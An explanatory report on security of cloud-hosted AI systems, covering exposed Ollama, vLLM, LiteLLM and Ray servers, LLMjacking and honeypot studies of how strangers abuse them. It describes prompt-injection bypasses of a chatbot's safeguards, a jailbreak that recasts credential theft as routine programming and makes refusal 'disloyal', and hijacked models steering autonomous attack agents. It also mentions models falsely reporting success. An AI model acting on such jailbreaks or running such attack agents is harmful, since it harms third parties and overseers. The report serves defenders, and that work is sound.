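# Cybersecurity of cloud-hosted AI systems: hijacking through internet exposure, and whether owners can detect misuse

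## How a cloud-hosted AI system works and who owns which part

A cloud-hosted AI system is a trained model that runs on rented or shared computers and takes requests over the internet. Companies choose this arrangement because the processors that large models need are expensive to buy and difficult to maintain. But if staff and customers can reach the system from anywhere, strangers can try to as well. Its machines hold things worth stealing, such as processor time, paid accounts with model companies, customers' records, and passwords to other systems.

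Attackers' interest in AI systems has grown fast. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a network of honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do. Sugue (2026), in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*, reports that attempts against known flaws in AI systems rose from about 680,000 to 6.2 million in a year. These figures count attempts on decoys, so they don't measure how many real systems were compromised.

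A cloud-hosted AI system can have three different owners: the developer that trained the model, the host that runs the computers, and the deployer that puts the model to use. One company can fill two or all three of these roles. Whether anyone notices a break-in depends on who is able to look for one.

Pell Boats, an invented deployer, is a twelve-person company that rents out canal boats. Customers ask the assistant on its website to find a free week, move a booking or refund a deposit.

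### The path of one request

A customer asks to move a trip to the 14th. The browser sends the message to Pell's application, an ordinary web program. The application adds the booking number, Pell's standing instructions to the model and a list of tools the model may request. It may also add a passage from Pell's cancellation terms. A data pipeline, a scheduled job that copies documents and old emails into a searchable store, keeps that material current. Anyone can reach the website, but outsiders should not be able to reach the pipeline's dashboard or the storage behind it. These often have their own web addresses, and one wrong setting makes them public.

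The application sends the whole bundle to a gateway, software that takes requests from many applications and forwards them to several model providers. The gateway holds the credentials for each provider, which are secrets that prove the right to use a service. The usual credential here is an API key, a long random string that the sender attaches to every request. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, can use a master key to create "virtual keys", which let Pell's programmers use a model server without direct access to it. In LiteLLM's set-up example, the gateway listens on every network connection the machine has, so it can be reached from the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall. A gateway is useful because Pell can cancel one programmer's key without disturbing anyone else, but it also puts all the valuable keys in one place.

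The request then reaches the inference server. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. When the server starts, it loads the model file, many gigabytes of numbers, into the memory of a graphics processor. For each request, the server splits the text into tokens, fragments of roughly a short word, and the processor computes the reply one token at a time. The server turns these tokens back into text and returns it by the same route the request took.

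Inference servers accept requests at several endpoints, which are network addresses for a model or tool. Some operators set no password on any endpoint, while others set one that covers less than they think. The *Security* page in the manual for vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, warns that vLLM's API key protects only addresses that begin with certain prefixes. The address `/invocations` leads to the same model and needs no key. Requests to other unprotected addresses can pause the server, cancel work in progress or update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. vLLM recommends putting the server behind a reverse proxy, which forwards requests only to a short list of allowed addresses. *OllamaDrama* (2026) explains that Ollama, a lighter program for running models, can forward requests to cloud-hosted models as well as run local ones, so a stranger who finds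 an open Ollama server may be able to reach those cloud-hosted models too.

Big models need several machines, which exchange intermediate results as they work. By default, vLLM sends all of this traffic unencrypted, and the underlying software accepts connections from anywhere without checks. vLLM also loads files from its cache folders without verifying their integrity. Some of the file formats can carry executable code, so anyone who can write to those folders may be able to run programs on the server.

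To move a booking, the model first replies with a structured request to look it up. Pell's application passes this request to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to models through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The MCP server queries the booking database with its own password and returns the result. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends it back through the gateway to the model. A model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal is called an agent.

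Tools turn words into actions, and the danger is easiest to see in one of vLLM's optional extras, a demonstration tool that runs Python code written by the model. The code runs in a container, a walled-off compartment of the machine, but by default the wall does not cover the network. Code inside may be able to reach the metadata service, an internal address from which programs on a rented machine fetch temporary cloud credentials. What a customer types influences what code the model writes. With that tool switched on, there is a possible route from Pell's chat box to Pell's cloud account. (vLLM enables no tool servers unless the operator asks for them.)

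AWS saw attacks rise sharply on self-hosted inference servers, gateways and MCP servers, according to Sugue. All three can hold cloud credentials or give access to sensitive data.

### Three ways to host the model

Pell can get its model in three ways: call a developer's service with an API key, use the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, or rent a machine and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The choice changes what each owner can see.

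| Arrangement | Developer sees | Host sees | Deployer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API key | Prompts, replies and the account behind them | Often the same company as the developer | Its own application's records, usage figures, the bill |
| Cloud platform | Possibly no requests at all | Every call it processes | A log of calls; the text too, if it turns that log on |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Nothing after the download | Machine load, network traffic, charges | Whatever it sets up to record |

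Security duties shift as well. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI generally assigns them to whoever performs the task. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wants exactly one party to be accountable for each component, and complains that without such assignments each party currently blames the next. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes a case that could easily be Pell's, in which a hidden instruction gets past a chatbot's safeguards and the chatbot reveals customers' personal details. The model's developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it. The platform is responsible for keeping each customer's processes separate. The application's builder is responsible for letting the chatbot reach those details, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and having an incident plan.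 Pell built its own application, so it has both of the last two sets of duties.

If Pell uses a developer's API key, it doesn't run the model itself. Pell has to secure its application, its tools and the key, and the developer is responsible for the rest. The developer also has the best view of the traffic. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) describes the serving platform as having full visibility and well-tested controls, including rate limits, content filters and blocks on particular devices. But the developer doesn't know Pell's business, so it can't tell whether a canal-boat company has a reason to translate legal letters at three in the morning.

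On a cloud platform, the developer and the host are usually different companies. The host runs the model and secures the machines, while Pell still designs the application and its safeguards. Microsoft says it secures the underlying services on its own platform and shares responsibility with the customer for design, tuning and integration. Pell now reaches the model through the same cloud account that may hold its bookings and backups. This is convenient for Pell, but it also makes a stolen login more useful to a thief. Some deals fit none of the usual categories. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers can run Anthropic's Claude models on AWS systems inside their own data centres, so the deployer has the building but another company owns the model.

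Renting a bare machine gives Pell the most control and the most work. CoSAI assigns the customer the operating system, the model server, the safeguards and the monitoring. The developer cannot withdraw the model or watch how people use it, and anyone who holds the weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, as *OllamaDrama* notes. The host is also a risk. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) points out that a company using someone else's infrastructure neither knows nor controls who can access the data stored there. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) counts the host's administrators and its other customers among the possible attackers. It recommends a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that shields a program's memory even from the people who run the machine. The paper calls this the only practical protection at present, though it slows processing and costs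 more. A separate section covers the danger from other customers on shared machines.

### What attackers want, and what counts as misuse

The simplest thing to steal is computing power. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, describes attackers who took over AI gateways to mine cryptocurrency. They used the AI part only to get in, and could have done the mining on any rented machine.

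Attackers also steal access to AI models, because a working key to a leading model is worth money whatever machine it came from. Security professionals call this LLMjacking, which means using someone else's language model or AI account without permission and at the victim's expense. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the credentials.

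Other intruders want to steal data and credentials or to control what the system does. Stolen credentials may also give them access to systems unrelated to AI. Pell's assistant can issue refunds, so an intruder who controls it can issue them too. An attacker can want both credentials and control. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy server running Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and watched an intruder steal its credentials and then try to misuse its agent.

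These aims leave different traces. Cryptocurrency mining keeps processors busy, and an attacker using a stolen key runs up model charges. A copied password may cost the owner nothing and leave no visible trace until someone uses it, and a fraudulent refund looks like a legitimate one in the accounts.

Compromise and misuse also differ. Compromise is control gained without permission, while misuse is harmful use, even by someone with authorised access. A Pell employee who writes scam emails with the company's key is misusing it, but the key is not compromised. If a stranger copies the key and uses it to summarise novels, the key is compromised, although no single request does any harm beyond its cost. A customer who talks the assistant into an undeserved refund is harder to classify, because the customer was allowed to use the chat box but not to control the payment tool. The distinction matters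 for detection because a search for harmful text will miss the stranger, and a search for strange logins will miss the employee.

### Why a stolen key passes the check

An inference server that requires an API key compares the key in each request with the one it expects. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* lists one error code for a request with no key and another for a request with an invalid key. A stolen key is still valid, so the server accepts it and runs the model without checking how the sender got it. Red Hat describes this as basic protection.

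The sender's network address is an unreliable sign of theft, because cloud programs change address often and an intruder who has taken over Pell's gateway sends from the address the server expects. Lee argues that a single request carries almost no information, since a prompt that trips a safety filter could come from a curious researcher, a typing mistake or the first probe of an attack. The evidence builds up over a session, in the number of refusals, the time of day and the gaps between requests, which are more regular for software than for people.

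Lee trained a detector on those patterns, using simulated traffic because no public set of labelled real traffic exists. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.993 at separating malicious sessions from harmless ones when judged against the true answers, though the simulation may explain much of that result. It scored 0.313 when judged against the labels that a provider's safety staff would have. The lower score points to a problem for real providers, who rarely learn for certain which sessions were malicious and so have trouble knowing how good their own detection is.

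### What the logs and the bill record

Suppose somebody uses stolen credentials to run a private chat service on Pell's Amazon Bedrock account one Sunday night. On Monday the bill is eight times the usual. The bill shows how much Pell owes and for which service, but it doesn't show whether the account was misused, because a busy bank-holiday weekend would also raise it.

The management log, called CloudTrail on AWS, records who called a cloud service, when, and for which operation. Pell might find that its gateway's identity made 40,000 model calls between midnight and 5 a.m. It would not find the messages, because CloudTrail records the call and the caller but not the text, according to Barking Iguana's *Flash Cards · Governance*. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* says customers must configure extra recording to capture some activity, including safety-filter checks.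 For a newer Bedrock endpoint, each event also notes whether the caller used a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*.

To read what the intruder asked, Pell needs a prompt log, the record of questions and answers. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this log contains the full request and reply, the time, the model, the caller's identity and the number of tokens. Role-play in the log, instead of questions about canal boats, would confirm the misuse. But AWS leaves the log off by default, and it does not record calls made through the newer endpoint. If Pell had not switched it on before Sunday, the company could not recover the text from AWS's logs afterwards.

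When all calls pass through a gateway, each one carries the gateway's identity, which doesn't show which customer or team made the call. Pell can have the gateway add a tag for each customer or team. AWS fills in every other field itself but takes these tags from the caller, so an intruder who controls the gateway can write any tags they want.

Management logs are still useful for reconstructing an intrusion. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* used CloudTrail to trace one across eight identities, four accounts and 16 days. The intrusion included 56 calls in 141 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person, though an owner's own software can also work in bursts. CloudTrail can also show an attacker covering their tracks. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* is a ready-made alarm that searches it every five minutes for signs that someone has changed the prompt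 log or turned it off.

Pell also needs a record of what an agent does. The prompt log can show a refund request from the model, but Pell has to check the payment system to learn whether money moved. CoSAI's list of what to record for agents therefore includes each tool call with its details, any human override and any attempt to cross a set boundary. On a rented machine, Pell would have to build nearly all of this logging itself, starting with a log at the reverse proxy. Until it did, the host's bill might be its only record.

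## Model servers left open to the internet

Thousands of model servers accept requests from anyone who finds them, so strangers often don't need a stolen key. The best-studied of these servers run Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. The owner in these cases is the deployer, who is also the host if the machine is at home or in the office.

### How an Ollama server becomes public

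By default, Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself, so only programs on the same machine can connect. Suppose Pell Boats, the invented canal-boat company, rents one machine for the model and another for its website. Pell's programmer then has to make the model reachable from the second machine. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, explains that this takes a change to one setting. The programmer sets Ollama to listen at 0.0.0.0, which means every network connection the machine has. If one of those connections is the public internet and no firewall blocks access, anyone can use the server.

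A login would limit the damage, but Ollama has none, and its maintainers have made clear that they don't plan to add one, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). Their position makes some sense when only the owner can reach the program, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the missing login in its database of software flaws, as *OllamaDrama* notes. Deployers therefore have to add a login themselves, usually by putting a password-checking proxy in front of the server.

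Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can manage its models as well as query them. They can list the installed models, read the standing instructions for each, download new models onto the owner's disk, create altered versions, delete models and upload them elsewhere. LeakIX warns that strangers can in some cases steal a model that a company has fine-tuned (trained further) on its own data.

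Hosting companies also contribute to the exposure. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, found in its survey *Ollama Drama* (2025) that open servers were concentrated at cloud hosts, many of which publish tutorials on installing a language model. Two other firms seemed to be setting up servers for customers, and Censys could not tell how much control those customers had over the settings. More than a quarter of the open servers were not on Ollama's usual port, 11434. A port is a number that identifies which program on a machine a connection is for. Some servers were on 11435 or 11439, and Censys suspects that their owners were trying to hide them, but a scanner that tries all 65,535 ports would still find them.

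The LiteLLM gateway has an optional login, according to Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*. If the deployer never sets a master key, the gateway accepts any key. Many deployers set one but keep the placeholder, `sk-1234`, which attackers have learned to try. Many other programs have the same problem. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 publicly reachable services across 15 programs for running language models. The dashboards of Ray, a system for spreading computing work over many machines, have also been open to the internet.

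### Why the counts differ so much

Published counts of open Ollama servers range from about a thousand to 175,000, mostly because the teams counted for different lengths of time.

SentinelLABS and Censys jointly scanned for 293 days and counted every host they saw at least once. Xu and colleagues did much the same for 362 days in *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), and *OllamaDrama* cites their total. The other counts are snapshots. Censys had counted the servers open on a single day the previous September, and LeakIX reported those its scanner could see in February 2026. Two more snapshots come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. One is in *OllamaDrama* and the other is in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by the newsletter insecurestack.

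| Who counted | Period | What the figure includes | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days | Every endpoint seen at least once | 152,137 |
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | All hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | The same day | Hosts left after removing likely decoys | 10,600 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers with no login | 12,269 |
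| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan's listing | Over 25,000 |
| *OllamaDrama* | 2026 | Shodan's listing | Nearly 20,000 |

A count over a long survey can be much higher than a count on a single day, and both can be right, because servers open and close during the survey. The average number of servers open on one day equals the number ever seen, multiplied by the average number of days each was open, divided by the length of the survey in days. With 175,108 hosts seen over 293 days, a daily figure of 20,000 would mean that the average host was open for about 33 days.

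The scan data allow a rough check of this. SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If they saw each open host about once a day, about that many hosts were open on a typical day, which is close to Shodan's figures and Censys's unfiltered count.

The average of 33 days combines very different hosts. About 13% of them, some 23,000 machines, appeared in more than 100 observations each, or about 240 on average, and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Another 36%, around 63,000, appeared only once. Their owners might have opened them for a short test, or the machines might have come back under another address. Scanners generally identify a machine by its address, and many broadband companies change their customers' addresses from time to time, so one home computer can be counted several times in a yearly total. SentinelLABS placed either 32%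 or 56% of the hosts on telephone and broadband networks, depending on how it classified them. The total of 175,108 is therefore probably higher than the number of machines, and higher still than the number of owners.

Decoys also inflate the figures. Censys found that over half of the hosts in its raw count were in a single Amazon network, and that over 70% of the hosts there were running 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, ran more than 26. Real model servers don't run as many services as those Amazon hosts did, so Censys discarded every host with over 45, which halved the count. The cut-off is a judgement, and it may have removed some real servers and kept some decoys that ran fewer services.

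The smallest figure, 1,139, came from a Shodan search by Cisco's security researchers in September 2025. Censys found 21,100 hosts that same month, so Shodan was missing the great majority of open servers. insecurestack ran Cisco's query again seven months later and got over 25,000. Censys's survey suggests that better indexing by Shodan could explain most of this 22-fold rise, though insecurestack argued that it could not. The number of open servers may have grown only slightly over those months.

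Not every open server is usable by a stranger. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 hosts it considered genuine, and only about 1,500 answered either one. Some of the others may have failed only because the scanner stopped waiting too soon. *OllamaDrama* reports that a real Ollama server took more than 50 seconds to answer when the model was not already in memory, and an attacker could wait that long. Some of the answers Censys received clearly came from working products. One quoted the Gospel of John in Portuguese, and several identified the system as a mental health aid.

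These findings suggest that between 10,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers are open to the internet at any moment, and that most stay open for months.

### What it means that half of them advertise tools

Ollama can list each model's capabilities. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions such as running code or searching a database. SentinelLABS took this as a sign that the machines were connected to other software, and rated open servers with tools as the most severe risk it found.

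The 48% figure counts deployers whose models are labeled as able to call tools, including any who have never connected one. Ollama normally passes the model's tool requests back to the program that sent the prompt, rather than running the tools itself. When Pell's own application calls the model, it uses Pell's tools, which can reach the booking database, but a stranger who calls the model directly supplies their own list of tools and runs them on their own machine.

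The owner's files are in danger when the exposed program is a whole application with its tools attached. Sekoia's decoy imitated such an application, so its intruder could try to misuse an agent. SentinelLABS also saw signs of servers that search a company's documents before answering. Someone who reaches one through its application could ask what passwords the documents contain.

The tool-calling ability that a bare model server advertises is mostly useful to people other than its owner. A model that can call tools can direct an agent, so an attacker who wants to run one without paying for the model has thousands of servers to choose from. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 hosts that were both capable and reliable, with an average uptime of 87%.

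### What strangers do when they find one

Counting open servers doesn't reveal whether anyone abuses them, so Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis of the Technical University of Denmark built a honeypot for their paper *OllamaDrama*. The honeypot, Ollure, imitates Ollama but has no model behind it. They ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In each place, one copy gave only fixed replies. The other kept track of each visitor, remembered which models the visitor had "installed" and could answer simple sums or repeat a phrase on request. All four added delays, because instant replies would have exposed the honeypot. The pretend download of a model with eight billion parameters took more than eight minutes.

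The decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Just over 79% of the interactions were only requests for information about which version was running and which models were installed or loaded. Another 19% were requests for model output, and the remaining 1.4% (3,983 requests) were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models.

Most of the prompts were tests. More than half were arithmetic questions such as seven times eight, and thousands more were instructions to repeat a number or reverse a string of letters. A program that collects working servers needs questions like these, each with one short answer it can check. Only 19 prompts were requests for dangerous content, such as a drug recipe.

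The total number of requests is a poor measure of how many people were interested. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of everything the study recorded, while the typical visitor sent two or three. The decoys with fixed replies received more than twice as many requests as the more convincing ones, from a similar number of addresses, which the team links to automated retries. Not all the visitors are criminals, since search engines and researchers also scan the internet constantly. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes two campaigns among 91,403 sessions on the company's own Ollama decoys, and GreyNoise judged that security researchers were probably behind one of them.

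*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a newer and larger set of decoys, 14 servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three quarters of the requests were again for inventory, and the daily rate per decoy was similar, at about 1,090 requests compared with about 870 for Ollure. However, only about 6% of Vectoral's visitors ever asked a model to generate anything, while 36% of Ollure's addresses used the main command for doing so. Vectoral's decoys also imitated LiteLLM and vLLM, which may attract different visitors.

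The actual attacks were few but varied. Some visitors tried to steal files. In 55 requests, they gave Ollama's download command a file path instead of a model name, such as the path to the file where Amazon's tools store cloud credentials. An older flaw in Ollama lets an attacker use such paths to learn about files on the machine.

Other visitors gave the download command a web address. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* explains that a vulnerable server fetches whatever address it receives from inside the owner's network. An outsider can't reach Pell's internal machines directly but may be able to make Pell's model server reach them. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. Common targets on Ollure included the cloud metadata service, which provides temporary credentials, and addresses the attackers controlled, where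 an incoming connection would prove that the attack had worked.

Several visitors tried to run programs on the server by putting scripts into the file that describes a new model. Some of the scripts would have installed XMRig, a common program for mining cryptocurrency. Others stayed within Ollama's normal functions. They asked for models that had been altered to no longer refuse harmful requests (501 attempts), created models under the names of well-known ones, or rewrote a model's standing instructions to make it ask users for Bitcoin. Somebody also created a model called Drakonchik ("little dragon"), with instructions to charm students into joining a supposed AI research institute.

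One visitor, on a Russian network, tried nearly everything in a burst. The requests used made-up model names containing what look like timestamps, which span eight seconds. Many of the names also contained catalogue numbers for software flaws, but some of those numbers don't exist or refer to flaws unrelated to Ollama. The requests look like the work of an automated script, perhaps one written by a language model, though the numbers alone can't prove it.

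Some of the quieter traffic had a financial motive. About 9,600 prompts named cloud-hosted models, and an Ollama server can forward such prompts to its owner's paid account if the owner has one. Another 172 requests told the model to pretend to be a particular stronger model, which would be useful to someone selling access to a cheap model under the name of an expensive one. There is a market for model access, and Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign that resold it at a discount.

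Ollure has no model, so it can't show what happens after a successful break-in. The credentials stolen from it would not work anywhere and its scripts never ran, so the team saw nobody gain higher privileges or move to another machine. The study also recorded no one using the decoys to direct attacks on third parties, but this is weak evidence because visitors usually test a server before trusting it with real work. Ollure can multiply but can't hold a conversation, so it would fail any serious test. Other decoys caught people directing such attacks in the months before Ollure started and during the same summer.

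### How hijacked models came to direct attacks

An attacking agent works in the same loop as Pell's booking assistant. The model proposes each step, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result. That program runs on a machine the attacker controls. An attacker who finds an open server only has to enter its address in the program's settings, and the server's owner then pays for every reply.

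Zenity Labs, a company that sells security for AI agents, caught three operators doing this on its decoys in March 2026. One sent a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions of Strix, an open-source agent for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The prompt directed the agent at a real French auction site. Repeated orders to try again followed, so a person was probably steering it. Zenity blocked the attempt. Another operator loaded 150 attack tools but never named a target, and a third supplied instructions for taking apart websites' code.

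The fullest record comes from the security company Sysdig. On 12 June 2026, its researchers saw someone in India connect an attack tool to an open Ollama server that they could observe. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a first session of about eight and a half hours and three more two days later that totalled about six and a half hours. The server had no login, so the attacker did not need to break in and started using it after checking that it replied.

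The tool divided an intrusion into stages and gave the model one narrow job at each. The model first identified the software on the target machine and matched it to known flaws. It then drafted code to exploit one of them. If that worked, it searched the captured files for passwords and chose the next command. The password stage made the most calls, well over a hundred. Another set of instructions linked the stages and kept the model going until it could run commands on the target.

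In one version the model could only propose attacks, and separate conventional code checked whether they had succeeded. This was sensible, because language models sometimes produce false reports of success. The operator also improved the tool as it ran, adding new stages during the first day and rewriting others two or three times. Two days later, all the stages were in place from the first request.

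Sysdig recorded no victims. Every target was on a private network, and the applications under attack were fictitious ones that the operator had set up for practice. On the second day, the addresses matched those of HackTheBox, a training site for security testers. Clark says the intention is unclear and the tool could have a legitimate use, although taking someone else's computing power for it is illegal either way. The case shows that a person used an open server to develop an attack tool for free, but not that a hijacked model has broken into anything.

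The operator had apparently built the tool for paid services. The tool requested three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama can't supply under those names. Clark concludes that the operator had replaced a paid service with a free one.

That same summer, Symantec researchers ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service, and an operator with more hostile intentions sent it the complete instructions for an agent. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operator instructed it to scan the internet for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned. The agent was also told to search for more open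 model servers, gateways and MCP servers, whose owners would then pay for further work.

The instructions included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that part of the jailbreak presented the theft of secrets as routine programming, and part gave the model a fictional character for whom refusing would be disloyal. A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a string. The string was an encoded script that would install mining software, hide it and erase the machine's logs. The script seems to have been written for servers that manage cameras.

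Symantec's decoy ran none of this, so nobody knows how far the agent would have got. The limit of 100,000 steps reflects the operator's ambition, and a hijacked model might not be able to keep to a plan for that long. Symantec's researchers found no new technique in the agent, but the combination worries them because an operator who can give a model a goal and leave it to work needs less skill than one who has to carry out each step. The agent was also rare, as most of the more than 127,000 requests that the decoy logged were scans, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files.

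What an attacker can do with an open server depends largely on the model it runs. In Censys's survey, about seven in eight of the models running on open servers took up less than 10 gigabytes, small enough to run on a good home computer. Models of that size can identify software from a line of text or pick passwords out of a file, but they are far weaker than the best commercial models at long, complicated tasks. That may be why the agent Symantec described also looked for gateways connected to paid accounts, and why its developers wrote a jailbreak for commercial models.

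### What an owner without prompt logs would have noticed

If the server in Sysdig's case had belonged to Pell Boats, the first session would have begun at 4.43 on a Friday afternoon, British time, and ended after one in the morning. Pell keeps no prompt log. Clark thinks the owner of such a server would see "elevated compute and an open port", but no sign of the attack tool.

The bill would be little help in detecting the misuse, because a rented machine costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. If Pell owned the machine, a graphics card drawing 350 watts for the whole session would use about three kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing roughly £1. Pell would see a charge only if its Ollama server were linked to a paid cloud account.

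Anyone who checked a graph of processor load would see that the server was busy on Friday night, and customers might find the booking assistant slow. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* advises companies to monitor how much AI computing they use and to set quotas for different employees. Eight hours of steady overnight work ought to stand out at a firm that rents out canal boats, but it wouldn't at a firm that processes documents every night.

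Pell's network monitoring probably wouldn't raise an alert either. Security software often looks for infected machines by watching for outgoing scans and attacks, but Pell's server would only receive and return text, while the attack came from the operator's machine. A victim who traced the attack would therefore find the address of the operator or of another hijacked computer, and would have no reason to contact Pell. SentinelLABS worries that attackers could use open servers in people's homes to make malicious traffic look like it came from an ordinary household. That can happen when a server fetches web addresses on command or has tools of its own, but a model that only answers prompts sends nothing to the victim.

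After the prompts themselves, the best evidence would be Ollama's request log, which normally records the time, caller's address, command and duration of each call. Hundreds of calls from a broadband connection in Hyderabad would be hard to explain, but an owner could easily miss them among the requests from strangers that any open server receives, several hundred a day if Ollure is typical. An owner who reads the log should discover that the server is public before any agent uses it, because a single call from an unknown outside address proves it.

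Zenity Labs suggests further signs, such as very large requests, long lists of tools and calls for models that the server doesn't have. An owner watching for the last of these would have caught Sysdig's operator, who kept requesting commercial models by name. An unfamiliar model taking up several gigabytes of disk space would also be a clue. Checking the size of requests usually requires a proxy in front of the server, and an owner who had installed one would probably have set a password on it.

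A prompt log would have made the case simple, because these servers keep no memory between calls and the attacker's program has to send its full instructions every time. Anyone who read even one of the requests that Zenity, Sysdig and Symantec captured could have seen what the attacker was trying to do. This is a rare advantage for defenders, but owners who believe that nobody else can reach their server don't use it.

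A cloud provider can sometimes notice an open model server before the deployer does, by scanning its own address ranges, and can then warn the customer or shut the machine down. Nobody can do this for servers on home connections. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type of 16% to 19% of the hosts it studied, depending on the method.

SiliconANGLE's *Sysdig detects AI-assisted malware exploiting Open WebUI misconfigurations* (2025) reports a real case from that year, in which one of Sysdig's customers exposed a training system by mistake. The system ran Open WebUI, a chat interface for self-hosted models, with administrator rights and no login. Attackers used it to deliver malware written with the help of AI. Researchers at Sysdig, the customer's security supplier, discovered the campaign. They had more to find than Pell would, because malware leaves files and running programs on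 the machine, while unauthorized questions to a model leave neither.

No one has measured how long owners of ordinary open servers take to detect misuse, because the people who caught these operators were watching on purpose. The scan data give a hint of how long owners take to close a server. If the scanners saw each host about once a day, the 23,000 persistent hosts were open for around eight months of a survey that lasted less than ten months. Some owners may have wanted a public server, but it is unlikely that most did.

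## The takeover of exposed Ray computing clusters

A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can use and tamper with its models, but one who finds an open Ray server can run any program on it and on every other machine connected to it. Ray is an open-source framework for spreading work over many machines, and R Street's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* lists training, tuning and serving AI models among its uses. In this section, "owner" means the deployer, which often rents the machines from a host.

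### Why Ray runs any code it receives

Pell Boats has one model on one rented machine, so it does not need Ray. A company that wants to train a model on ten million photographs may need it, because a single machine could take months. A programmer marks the parts of the program that can run separately. Ray sends each part to a machine with free processors and collects the results. One machine, the head node, keeps track of the others.

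Programmers can submit jobs through the head node's dashboard, a web page that also accepts requests from other programs, normally on port 8265. A job is a command like one a programmer would type at the machine's own keyboard. It could start a training run, delete a folder or download a file from a criminal's website. Ray runs any of these because it has no way to check which programs its users need. Until late 2025, Ray also had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could submit a job.

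### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In November 2023, security researchers published five entries about Ray in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Anyscale, which develops Ray, fixed four of the flaws but rejected the fifth entry, CVE-2023-48022, which covers the way Ray's job service runs code from strangers. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and marks it as disputed.

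Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) gives the company's reasons. Ray is designed to run code sent over a network, so a person who gets it to run code gains nothing that Ray doesn't already offer every user. Protection has to come from a firewall outside the cluster that keeps untrusted machines away. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that deployers would rely on it and neglect the firewall. That fear is reasonable, since a partial safeguard such as vLLM's API key could easily mislead a deployer in this way.

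The critics' case depends on what deployers do. *InferD* (2026), a paper on decoys for AI servers, argues that much AI software assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to supply one, which makes exposure "the predictable default outcome". Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, write that a disputed flaw is harder to defend against because there is no repaired version to install. A deployer can apply every update and still have an open cluster. According to VentureBeat, their employer, the security company Oligo, named the flaw ShadowRay because disputed flaws don't appear in security scans.

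The disagreement is over whether software should stay safe when its users ignore the manual, not over what happens when a stranger reaches the dashboard. The critics have the stronger argument, because a login would have stopped the attacks described below, in which intruders found and used a job service that did not require one. Anyscale's own hosted version of Ray already had a login.

Anyscale also promised in 2023 to add a login to the open-source version as a second layer of defence. Saglam (2025) announced it two years later in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, three days after Oligo's report on the second campaign, and called its absence "a missing layer". The login uses one long secret shared by every machine in the cluster, and at first deployers had to switch it on themselves. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*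 lists leaving the login off by default as a flaw in its own right, with a severity of 9.3. According to Ray's manual, the login is on by default from version 2.59 for clusters on a single machine and from version 2.61 for all clusters.

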